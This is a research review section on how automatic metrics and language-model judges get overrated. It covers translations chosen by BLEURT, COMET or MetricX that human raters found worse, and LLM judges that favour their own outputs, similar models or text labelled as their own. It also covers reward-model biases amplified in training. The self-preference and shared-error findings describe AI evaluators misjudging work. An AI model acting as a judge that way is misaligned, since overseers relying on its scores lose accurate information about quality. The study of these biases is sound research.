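The translators rated the translations selected with BLEURT significantly better than those from beam search. The BLEU score of the selected translations was nearly nine points lower, so a team that relied on BLEU would have rejected a real improvement. Selecting translations with YiSi raised the YiSi score, but human raters penalized the output more heavily.

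Even in this successful case, BLEURT scored the translations chosen with BLEURT above the human translation, 79.0 to 75.6, although their penalty was more than four times the human translation's. For German to English, choosing translations with BLEURT lowered the penalty only from 0.345 to 0.272.

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used the method to look for errors that a metric does not penalize enough. They sampled 100 drafts per sentence in German–English and English–German, then compared the drafts selected using COMET with those selected using older metrics. For a German sentence about a musician named Green leaving a band in 1970, the draft selected using COMET gave the year as 1980. Another selected draft misspelled the Algerian president's name, "Tebboune", as "Tebboene". In several such cases,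 most of the other drafts had the right number or name.

They then checked every number in the chosen translations, discounting harmless changes such as "15:00" for "3 pm".

| Metric that chose the output | Numbers with a genuine error |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET trained on Direct Assessment scores | 7.2% |
| COMET trained on MQM scores | 16.6% |

In a test at WMT21, COMET mostly scored a correct human translation above a copy with the numbers swapped. But its penalty was apparently too small, so a draft with a wrong date could still score highest if it was better in other ways. This weakness matters less in ordinary evaluation, because beam search made fewer of these errors than any of the MBR versions. When a metric is used to choose from a hundred varied drafts, its mistakes have many more chances to affect the output.

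Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with synthetic examples to make it more sensitive to these errors, but this fixed only part of the problem. The German-to-English translations chosen using COMET improved from 90.3 to 92.7, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the numbers in the source, while beam search scored 95.9.

### Gemini with 128 drafts per sentence

Kovacs and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind with both a modern language model and human ratings. They prompted Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro with five example translations and sampled 128 drafts of each sentence, in 14 language pairs. To choose among the drafts, they used MBR decoding with each of twelve reference-based metrics, and the direct scores from each of five quality estimation metrics. A few of these metrics covered only African or Indian languages. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most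 probable token at each step.

The table shows averages over all language pairs. Higher scores are better except for MetricX, which predicts an error penalty. The last row is for an ensemble, which uses several metrics together to make the choice.

| Chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | Sentence BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 26.4 |
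| MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 18.5 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 23.2 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 21.0 |
| Sentence BLEU | 1.61 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 27.1 |
| Ensemble | 1.09 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 25.7 |

Each metric's score was best when that metric was used to choose the translations. Choosing by MetricX cut the MetricX penalty by more than half, while sentence BLEU fell by almost a third. Related metrics also improved. XCOMET-XXL rose by 3.2 points, and the penalty from MetricX-QE, the quality estimation version of MetricX, fell from 1.16 to 0.557.

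However, the neural metrics COMET-22 and BLEURT both scored the translations chosen using MetricX slightly below those from greedy decoding. A developer would therefore have seen a large improvement on MetricX and XCOMET but a decline on COMET-22, BLEURT and BLEU.

### Human ratings of the Gemini translations

To find out which group of metrics was right, Kovacs and colleagues had raters mark errors under MQM in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The same rater scored every version of a passage, so a strict or lenient rater affected all versions alike.

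| Language pair | Greedy | MetricX | MetricX-QE | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2.22 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 1.89 |
| Chinese–English | 2.56 | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.49 |
| English–Swahili | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| English–Hausa | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| English–Hindi | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| English–Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.31 |
| All six | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.77 | 1.27 |

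Overall, the raters found MetricX's choices no better than greedy decoding and MetricX-QE's significantly worse. MetricX uses the same 0-to-25 penalty scale as the raters, so its scores can be compared directly with theirs. MetricX's scores implied that errors would fall by more than half, but the raters found slightly more errors. In Chinese to English, they rated MetricX's choices significantly worse than greedy decoding.

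The results for other single metrics were similar. For German, COMET-22's choices had a lower penalty than greedy decoding (2.07), but XCOMET-XXL's (2.74) and CometKiwi-XXL's (2.96) had higher ones. For Chinese to English, all three did worse than greedy decoding.

The ensemble ranked the 128 drafts by each of its metrics and chose the draft with the best average rank. Its metrics included MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and BLEU, but not XCOMET or CometKiwi, whose licences restrict commercial use. The ensemble did better than greedy decoding in all six language pairs, and the overall difference was significant (p < 0.001). Removing the metrics based on word overlap, such as BLEU, made almost no difference (1.28).

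Kovacs and colleagues suggest that different metrics overrate different bad translations, so a translation that only one metric overrates is unlikely to get a good average rank. Another result fits this explanation. When they used MetricX-QE to pick the best 32 drafts and MetricX to make the final choice, the penalty was 1.53, no better than greedy decoding. The same two-stage procedure with a more varied set of metrics scored 1.27 and needed much less computing than full MBR decoding with all of them. Two closely related metrics apparently share too many errors for one to correct the other. Some of the ensemble's gain could also come from averaging out random noise in the metrics, because the experiment doesn't separate the effects of noise and bias.

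XCOMET-XXL was not used to choose either MetricX's output or the ensemble's, but it still ranked them differently from the human raters. It scored MetricX's choices highest (85.5), then the ensemble's (85.2), then greedy decoding (82.3). The raters put the ensemble first and found greedy decoding at least as good as MetricX's choices. The automatic averages cover more languages than the human ones, but the disagreement also appears within single language pairs. Where raters found a single metric's choices significantly worse than greedy decoding, other neural metrics scored those choices significantly better.

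### A seller who hadn't shipped yet

One Chinese sentence shows how this happens. The writer has phoned a shop to ask whether an order has been sent. The next sentence, 卖家说还没，下午才能发, means "The seller said not yet, it can't be sent until the afternoon." For the scores below, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL compared each translation with a real reference, while CometKiwi-XXL used only the source.

| Chosen by | Version of "not yet" | Human penalty | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL |
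|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | "not yet" | 1 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.83 |
| MetricX and XCOMET-XXL | "they don't have it in stock yet" | 11 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.70 |
| MetricX-QE | "he hadn't shipped it" | 0 | 0.438 | 0.997 | 0.78 |
| Ensemble | "not yet" | 2 | 0.608 | 0.998 | 0.84 |

MetricX and XCOMET-XXL independently selected the same mistranslation, which adds a shortage of stock that isn't in the source. It sounds natural for a seller and reads more smoothly than the greedy version, but it received ten penalty points for accuracy. CometKiwi-XXL scored it lowest of the four. The ensemble's selection avoided the mistake, but the rater gave it two penalty points for fluency, one more than the greedy version received.

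Kovacs and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such errors: MetricX doesn't use the source sentence, so in MBR decoding, fluent but invented content that appears in many drafts will score well. That can't fully explain this error, because XCOMET-XXL does use the source and selected the same translation. Both metrics also scored the mistranslation best of the four when comparing it with a correct human reference, so an ordinary evaluation with either metric would have missed the error.

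### The conflict with the 2021 ratings

In 2021 professional translators clearly preferred English-to-German translations chosen with BLEURT, and later studies also found that people preferred MBR output to ordinary decoding. Kovacs and colleagues think the base systems have changed. When a system's ordinary output was clumsy, using a metric to choose more fluent drafts could improve it, and the improvement outweighed any loss of accuracy. Large language models already write fluently, so choosing drafts this way improves their output less but still makes it less accurate.

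The breakdown of penalties over all six pairs is broadly consistent with this:

| Type of error | Greedy | MetricX | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Other (style, terminology, local conventions) | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Fluency errors were already rare, and choosing by MetricX didn't reduce them. It improved style and related matters, but accuracy worsened by a larger amount. Choosing by the ensemble brought similar improvements in style and also improved accuracy.

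The 2021 study provides some further support. Its German-to-English system was already strong, with a lower penalty than the human translation (0.345 against 0.447), and choosing translations with BLEURT lowered the penalty by only 0.07. Its English-to-German system was much weaker than the human translator, and choosing with BLEURT lowered the penalty by 0.37. The comparison covers only one language pair, and different raters scored each direction.

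Testing the explanation properly would require applying the same metric to an old and a new system and having the same people rate the results, which neither study did. Freitag and colleagues also sampled 1,000 drafts, while the other study sampled 128. More importantly, the metric that succeeded in 2021 was BLEURT, and the Gemini raters never saw translations that BLEURT alone had chosen.

Kovacs and colleagues tried to fill this gap by checking how well BLEURT's scores agreed with the ratings they had. With other drafts in place of a reference, BLEURT's correlation with the ratings was 0.134 for German and 0.271 for Chinese to English, compared with 0.089 and 0.289 for MetricX. They concluded that a different metric probably wouldn't have given much better translations. But other metrics had picked most of the rated translations, as Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge, so these translations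 are weak evidence of what BLEURT would have picked from all 128. The change in base systems is a plausible reason for the conflict, and the change of metric could be another.

They also checked whether subject matter had an effect, because the newer test sets included speech transcripts and social media posts, which were rare in the metrics' training data. They found no clear pattern.

### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

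In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with Tower-v2, from the same family as the system that led the WMT24 automatic ranking. Most of the team worked at Unbabel, the company that developed both Tower and COMET. They sampled 20 drafts per sentence from the seven-billion-parameter version. For English to Chinese, choosing by COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEURT from 72.9 to 72.6. Choosing by BLEURT raised BLEURT to 74.3 and slightly lowered COMET. In the other three language pairs, choosing by either metric raised the scores on the neural metrics.

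They also let two language models built for scoring text, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, do the choosing. These are the results for Chinese to English, where higher is better in every column:

| Chosen by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.8 | 81.6 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.9 | 82.3 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 47.0 | 80.8 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
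| InstructScore | 47.2 | 81.0 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

The results for the two language model judges were much the same as for the neural metrics. Each judge scored the translations selected with it far higher than any others, and scored those selected with the other judge slightly above greedy decoding. COMET and chrF scored both sets below greedy decoding.

Pombal and colleagues then looked at individual sentences to see how the distortion arises. When they replaced the seven-billion-parameter Tower with the 70-billion-parameter one, a genuine improvement, COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they instead chose translations by COMET, the scores moved in the same direction for about 63%, and about a third of the sentences went up on COMET but down on chrF. A minority of sentences therefore caused the disagreement between the average scores. Choosing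 by BLEURT distorted COMET scores in a similar way, though less strongly.

The same distortion appeared in a comparison with human ratings from WMT24. Relative to the same four rival systems, Tower scored higher on COMET than its human ratings would predict, and GPT-4 did not. This part of the study is weaker evidence because GPT-4 and Tower differ in much more than their use of COMET.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used a small, older system, Meta's M2M100 with 418 million parameters. They sampled 256 German translations of each English sentence and tried five metrics for choosing among them. The table gives the change from ordinary sampled output.

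| Chosen by | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +4.9 |

The largest gain in each row is again on the metric used to choose the translations. Two alternative forms of MBR decoding showed the same pattern. Soetedjo and colleagues call the effect overfitting and warn that larger pools of drafts make it worse. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the number of candidates stayed at 256 and only the number of drafts used for comparison changed. As that number rose from 4 to 256, scores improved on the other metrics as well as on the one used to choose.

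Choosing outputs by COMET improved the scores on every metric in the table except BLEU, as one would expect if a weaker system still has real quality to gain from the method. Human ratings of these outputs could have tested Kovacs and colleagues' explanation of the 2021 results, but Soetedjo and colleagues used only automatic metrics for this comparison.

Other researchers still use neural metrics to evaluate output selected with neural metrics. In *Unveiling the Power of Source*, Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025) selected drafts with COMET-22 and CometKiwi and judged the results mainly by XCOMET-XXL and MetricX. They argue that the latter two are reasonably independent of the selection metrics because they were trained on MQM ratings, while the selection metrics were trained only on Direct Assessment scores. They also cite Kovacs and colleagues' finding that such metrics still correlate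 with human judgments of MBR output.

That correlation is weak. For individual translations, it ranged across language pairs from 0.07 to 0.28 for XCOMET-XXL and from 0.07 to 0.25 for MetricX. The Gemini experiment also included almost the same comparison that Lyu and colleagues rely on. When COMET-22 chose the drafts, XCOMET-XXL and MetricX scores both improved over greedy decoding. Raters gave COMET-22's choices a slightly lower penalty than greedy decoding for English to German (2.07 against 2.22) and a slightly higher one for Chinese to English (2.65 against 2.56).

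## Experiments on language model judges that favour their own kind

In the tuning experiments, a metric overrated a translation system that it had guided. A language model can also overrate text that it did not help choose, if it or a closely related model wrote the text. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) ran an early systematic test of this in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*. They built 20 metrics from versions of BART, T5, GPT and other language models, and used them to score news summaries that the same models had written.

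The score is simply the log-probability that the model assigns to a summary h, given some other text S:

score(h) = Σₜ log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, S)

A summary scores well if the model would have been likely to write it, given either the news article or a human-written reference summary. The translation metric Prism-src works similarly. Some of the models had no training in summarisation, and others had been trained on one of two collections, CNN/Daily Mail or XSUM, the second of which has one-sentence summaries. Liu and colleagues took 500 articles from each collection.

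The metrics tended to give their highest scores to summaries from the same model they were built on, especially when the model size and training dataset also matched. The effect was stronger when the metric saw only the article and no reference, which fits Deutsch and colleagues' argument about translation. Shared training data sometimes mattered more than shared design. For example, T5 metrics trained on XSUM scored summaries from an XSUM-trained BART above those from a T5 with no summarization training.

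Length explains part of this pattern. Most of the BART and GPT metrics favoured long summaries, and BART without summary training wrote some of the longest. The best evidence that quality doesn't explain the rest comes from 100 articles whose summaries were rated by experts. BART's summaries averaged 4.57 out of 5 and T5's 4.52, yet BART and T5 metrics each tended to favour their own model's summaries. Liu and colleagues consider this sample too small for firm conclusions.

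### Chat models and their own summaries

A chat model can judge two texts by answering a question about them instead of reporting probabilities for each. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether such a judge favours its own text because it can tell which text is its own. They call this ability self-recognition, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself.

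Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model each summarise 1,000 articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one from another source, and asked in one test which was better and in another which the model had written. They asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice for 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's for 58% and Llama 2's for 89%.

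GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings, but they found indirect evidence of bias by comparing the judges with each other. If GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, a GPT-3.5 judge with the same standards should pick its own 30% of the time, so the two figures should add up to 100%. The sum was higher for each pair of judges, so both models must sometimes have chosen their own summary of the same article. Different standards could produce the same result, though, if each model writes summaries of the length or style that it scores highly.

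Panickssery and colleagues next trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With examples from 500 articles, both exceeded 90% accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion. Other versions learned unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and their self-recognition and self-preference scores showed the same relationship. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference, but acknowledge that it isn't proof. Another possibility is that training made the models more consistent. A judge whose answer depends on the order of the summaries scores close to 50% on both self-recognition and self-preference, so anything that makes it more consistent could move both scores together.

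### Comparing judges with people's votes

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added the missing human judgments. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers to the same question, and had eight of the chatbots judge pairs that included their own answers. They defined bias as a difference between two rates of agreement:

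bias = P(judge picks own answer | user picked it) − P(judge picks rival's answer | user picked it)

GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 users who had picked its answer (0.945), but with only 118 of the 278 who had picked the rival's (0.425). The difference, 0.520, was the highest bias of the eight models. Two smaller models, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, also had a clear bias. The other biases were mostly close to zero, and three were negative.

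In one conversation, the user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. The user preferred GPT-3.5's answer. When the two models judged the answers, GPT-3.5 also preferred its own answer, and GPT-4 picked its own.

The figure of 0.520 probably overstates the bias, because users sometimes vote for the worse answer. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is truly better in 90 of 100 pairs and that one vote in ten is mistaken. Users then pick GPT-4 in 82 pairs and are right in 81 of them. They pick the rival in 18 pairs and are right in only nine. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes for the rival, so its measured bias would be 0.49. Any model that usually wins will look biased by this measure unless the votes are very accurate.

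Wataoka and colleagues also proposed a cause. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer y, and x is the user's question. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model because it wrote them by choosing probable tokens. Among six open models, most were more likely to pick the answer with lower perplexity, and four showed this tendency more strongly than human users did. For a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges were about as likely to pick another model's answer as their own.

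If judges favour their own output because its wording is predictable to them, they should also favour output from related models, whose wording is predictable to them too. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because they couldn't obtain perplexities from it.

### Judges that make the same mistakes as a contestant

Leaderboards often exclude the judge model from the ranking to avoid self-preference. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes, which excluding the judge would not prevent.

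Counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of similarity, because good models agree whenever they are both right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of the questions by chance. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Their measure is called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

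It is zero for unrelated models and approaches 1 for models that confidently give the same answers. In one example, two models answer two questions with two options each.

| Question | Model 1's probabilities for A and B | Model 2's probabilities for A and B | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | A |
| 2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | B |

1. If each model drew its answers at random from these probabilities, they would agree on question 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. For question 2 the figure is 0.56, so the observed agreement is 0.61.
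2. Model 1 gives the correct answer an average probability of (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. For Model 2 the average is also 0.55.
3. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right with probability 0.55 × 0.55 and both wrong with probability 0.45 × 0.45. With only one wrong option, being wrong together means agreeing, so the chance agreement is 0.505. (With more options, the second term is divided by the number of wrong ones.)
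4. The similarity is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.21.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to nine judges and 39 contestants, using 8,707 exam questions that also make sense without their answer options. The models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers calculated similarity and accuracy from the multiple-choice answers, and the judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

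Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple choice, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

A capable judge will resemble capable contestants, so some of this correlation reflects ability rather than bias. To control for this, Goel and colleagues removed the part of both the judges' scores and the similarities that the contestants' accuracy could predict, then correlated the remainders. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges but remained significant for all of them. Similarity generally mattered more for the small judges' scores, and accuracy mattered more for the large judges' scores.

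The control is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice accuracy, while the judges marked free text. When Goel and colleagues had five models mark the free-text answers against the answer key, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did better than their multiple-choice results suggested. The Qwen judge's higher scores for the smaller Qwen model may therefore have been partly deserved. The effect also appeared with judges from the Llama and Mistral families, so better free-text answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Goel and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability.

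They also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. If this trend holds for newer models, it will become harder to find a capable judge that doesn't share the errors of the models it ranks.

### Models trained on a relative's answers

Two models may also be alike because one learned from the other. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers that a larger one wrote, since answers from people cost more. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour a student if they are related to the model that wrote its training data. The two count as related if they are the same model, if one derives from the other, or if both belong to one family. The bias was stronger for closer relationships and for students trained on a larger share of synthetic text.

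WMT25 didn't bar judges from competing, but doing so would not prevent this, because the student is a different model and may come from a different company. The link can also be hard to discover if developers don't disclose the sources of their training data.

Changing the share of synthetic data in a student model's training is a good way to look for a cause, since the student's design can stay the same. A rise in one judge's scores wouldn't be enough to show bias, because training on a strong model's answers can also make the student better. The sign of bias is that a related judge's scores rise more than those of an unrelated judge or a person.

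### Another model's wrong answer as a baseline

Roytburg and colleagues posed the strongest challenge to these findings. A judge may be bad at marking questions it can't answer, so they compared how often it voted for its own worse answer with how often it voted for another model's worse answer, each shown beside the same better answer. They counted only the excess votes for its own answer as self-preference.

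They applied this to the tasks of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. These are some of the results:

| Task | Judge | Cases | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | Llama 3.1 8B | 690 | 42.4% | 3.1 |
| German–English translation | Gemma 2 9B | 147 | 23.3% | 8.1 |
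| General requests | Gemma 2 9B | 324 | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| General requests | Qwen2.5 3B | 1,370 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Exam questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Exam questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 72B | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| News summaries (CNN) | GPT-4 | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Self-preference remained mainly in larger models, and more often on exam questions, general requests and tests of truthfulness than in mathematics. In translation, all three judges tested showed significant self-preference, but for two of them it was only about three points. Some of the largest effects are based on very few cases, because strong models rarely give the worse answer.

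The finding about GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summaries was reversed on both news collections, where the two models were less likely to vote for a worse summary if it was their own than if it was another model's. This reversal is open to doubt because GPT-5, which comes from the same family as both judges, decided which summaries were worse. If it shares their preferences, it would have marked a GPT-4 summary as worse only when the fault was obvious, and GPT-4 would then have been less likely to vote for it. The translation verdicts came from a panel of three models used in *Beyond the Surface*, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was among the judges tested.

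The two wrong answers in the control may also differ in quality, with one nearly right and the other absurd. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only answers with the same mistake, and then only models of similar overall ability. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

Even a judge with no excess self-preference can distort a ranking. Suppose models J and R each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have no failures in common. When J acts as judge, it marks every answer correctly on the 70 questions it can solve and approves a random half of the answers on the other 30.

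| | J's answers | R's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 70 | 70 |
| Approved on the 70 questions J can solve | 70 | 40 |
| Approved on the 30 questions J can't solve | 15 | 15 |
| Total approved | 85 | 55 |

J beats an equally good rival by 30 points, although as the judge it treats its own answers like anyone else's. A third model that failed on the same 30 questions as J would also score 85. Roytburg and colleagues' control would correctly show no self-preference, but the error is still a shared bias because it favours models like the judge. This error may also be part of what Goel and colleagues measured, since a contestant that resembles the judge tends to fail on questions the judge can't mark.

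Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression would produce a different result from the same data, because it doesn't account for whether the judge could solve the questions. With J and R as the only contestants, it would count the gap as self-preference. The regression is therefore more useful for checking whether a leaderboard is fair, while the control is better for finding out whether a judge responds to a text being its own. Roytburg and colleagues object that the regression doesn't separate harmful self-preference from the legitimate kind. It does remove whatever preference the human ratings justify, but it estimates an average bonus, which doesn't show how often the judge picked the wrong winner.

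### Checklists instead of overall scores

A newer kind of evaluation replaces the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met, which leaves less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether it also removes self-preference. They began with criteria that a computer can check, taken from 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas" and from 5,685 tests of whether programs worked.

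For each of 12 judges, the researchers calculated how often it passed outputs that had failed a criterion. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on unrelated models' outputs. A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failed outputs and 2% of unrelated models' failed outputs has a ratio of 3.

On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two judges. The programming tests gave much larger ratios, including 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the largest Qwen 3 model had a ratio of 0.8. GPT-5's ratio may overstate the problem, because its verdicts were right 97% of the time overall. It probably passed very few of the other models' failed programs, so even a moderate error rate on its own programs would give a large ratio.

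A strong programmer's remaining mistakes are also likely to be subtle. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges marked them correctly. In the hardest group GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, but GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1. The grouping doesn't rule out Roytburg and colleagues' explanation, because a model that misunderstood a problem could write a faulty program and then judge it correct for the same reason. Another model's program that failed the same test would be a better comparison.

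On the simple instructions, judges showed much less self-preference when they used a rubric than when they compared two outputs directly, a common alternative, perhaps because a model's own output is easier to pick out beside another. Asking the judge for a single score gave about the same bias as a rubric.

Pombal and colleagues then used HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Many of the criteria are matters of opinion, such as whether the tone is suitable. There was no answer key, so they took the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. They calculated how far each judge's score for a model departed from the reference, then subtracted the judge's average departure to remove general leniency.

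GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. No other judge gave GPT-5 more than 1.9 or Gemma 3 4B more than 4.9. But five of the 12 judges scored themselves lower than the reference after the adjustment. The majority verdict includes members of every model family in the test, so it isn't neutral and could hide some of the bias.

Judges were also more likely to excuse their own failures on negative criteria, which describe something an answer should not do, and on criteria about communication or emergency referrals. They showed comparatively little self-preference on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

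Studies point to different causes of self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that it was more closely related to self-recognition and output length than to perplexity, which Wataoka and colleagues had proposed as the cause. *Beyond the Surface* links it to the style of the answers and to the data used in the judge's later training. Several of these causes may operate together, since a model's training data affects both its style and its perplexity on a given text.

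### Labels that say who wrote the text

Chae and colleagues removed style from the experiment by having models choose from the same sentences, so a judge couldn't recognise its own wording. They gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a list of 200 one-sentence story elements and asked each to choose 20 that would work together. Each model made 30 selections, and all ten scored every selection from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

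When the selections had no labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own higher on average. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. That average excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, but the effect was also not significant in an alternative analysis that included all ten.

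They then paired selections of similar quality and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections with the first label scored 0.43 points higher than those with the second, regardless of who had made them. Six judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2024. Swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of their two news collections.

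Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

The judges showed no preference without labels, but this doesn't show that they are neutral about ordinary text, because the experiment removed the wording that might have triggered a preference. The labels' effect matters mainly where a model knows which work is its own, for instance when developers ask it to criticise and improve its previous answer.

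### Search engines that rank with the judge's model

Search engines have a similar problem, even when no language model wrote the pages. A search engine's ranker orders pages for each query, and developers evaluate it by checking whether the top pages are relevant. People used to judge relevance, but language models can now do it, and they can also serve as rankers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* warns that a judge may then favour systems built on its own model, and that developers may optimise their systems for the judge's errors instead of for what people find relevant.

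As an extreme hypothetical example, people might consider pages 1, 4 and 5 relevant to a query, while a language model considers pages 1, 2 and 3 relevant.

| Ranker | Top three pages | Relevant according to the model | Relevant according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same model as the judge | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uses another method | 1, 4, 5 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first ranker gets a perfect score because the judge repeats the estimate that produced the ranking. The same circularity arises in translation when the metric that chose an output through quality estimation decoding also evaluates it. Neither self-recognition nor predictable wording causes this, so hiding the rankers' names or rewriting the pages in a neutral style wouldn't help. Using a different model as the judge might help, but only to the extent that its mistakes about relevance differ from the ranker's.

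## Experiments on reward models and the models they train

A judge that only ranks systems can put them in the wrong order, but a reward model's errors also affect the model that developers train to get high scores from it. If the reward model overrates long answers, the other model learns to write them and may soon produce answers longer than any in the reward model's training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that good predictions on the original data don't guarantee good predictions on these new answers.

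A bias that both models share makes this worse. The model in training, called the policy, usually starts as a working chatbot, and developers penalise it for drifting too far from that starting point. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty is

P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward's effect multiplies the policy's existing tendencies. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the policy starts out three times as likely to give the first. If the reward model has the same leaning and scores the first answer one point higher, then with β = 1 the ratio rises from 3 to 3 × e, or about 8. A reward model with the opposite leaning, which scores the first answer one point lower, would reduce the ratio to about 1.1.

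### One hotel review for every sentence

Translation researchers can watch this process with ordinary metrics. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation systems against each of six metrics with a method called minimum risk training:

1. Train a system on human translations in the usual way.
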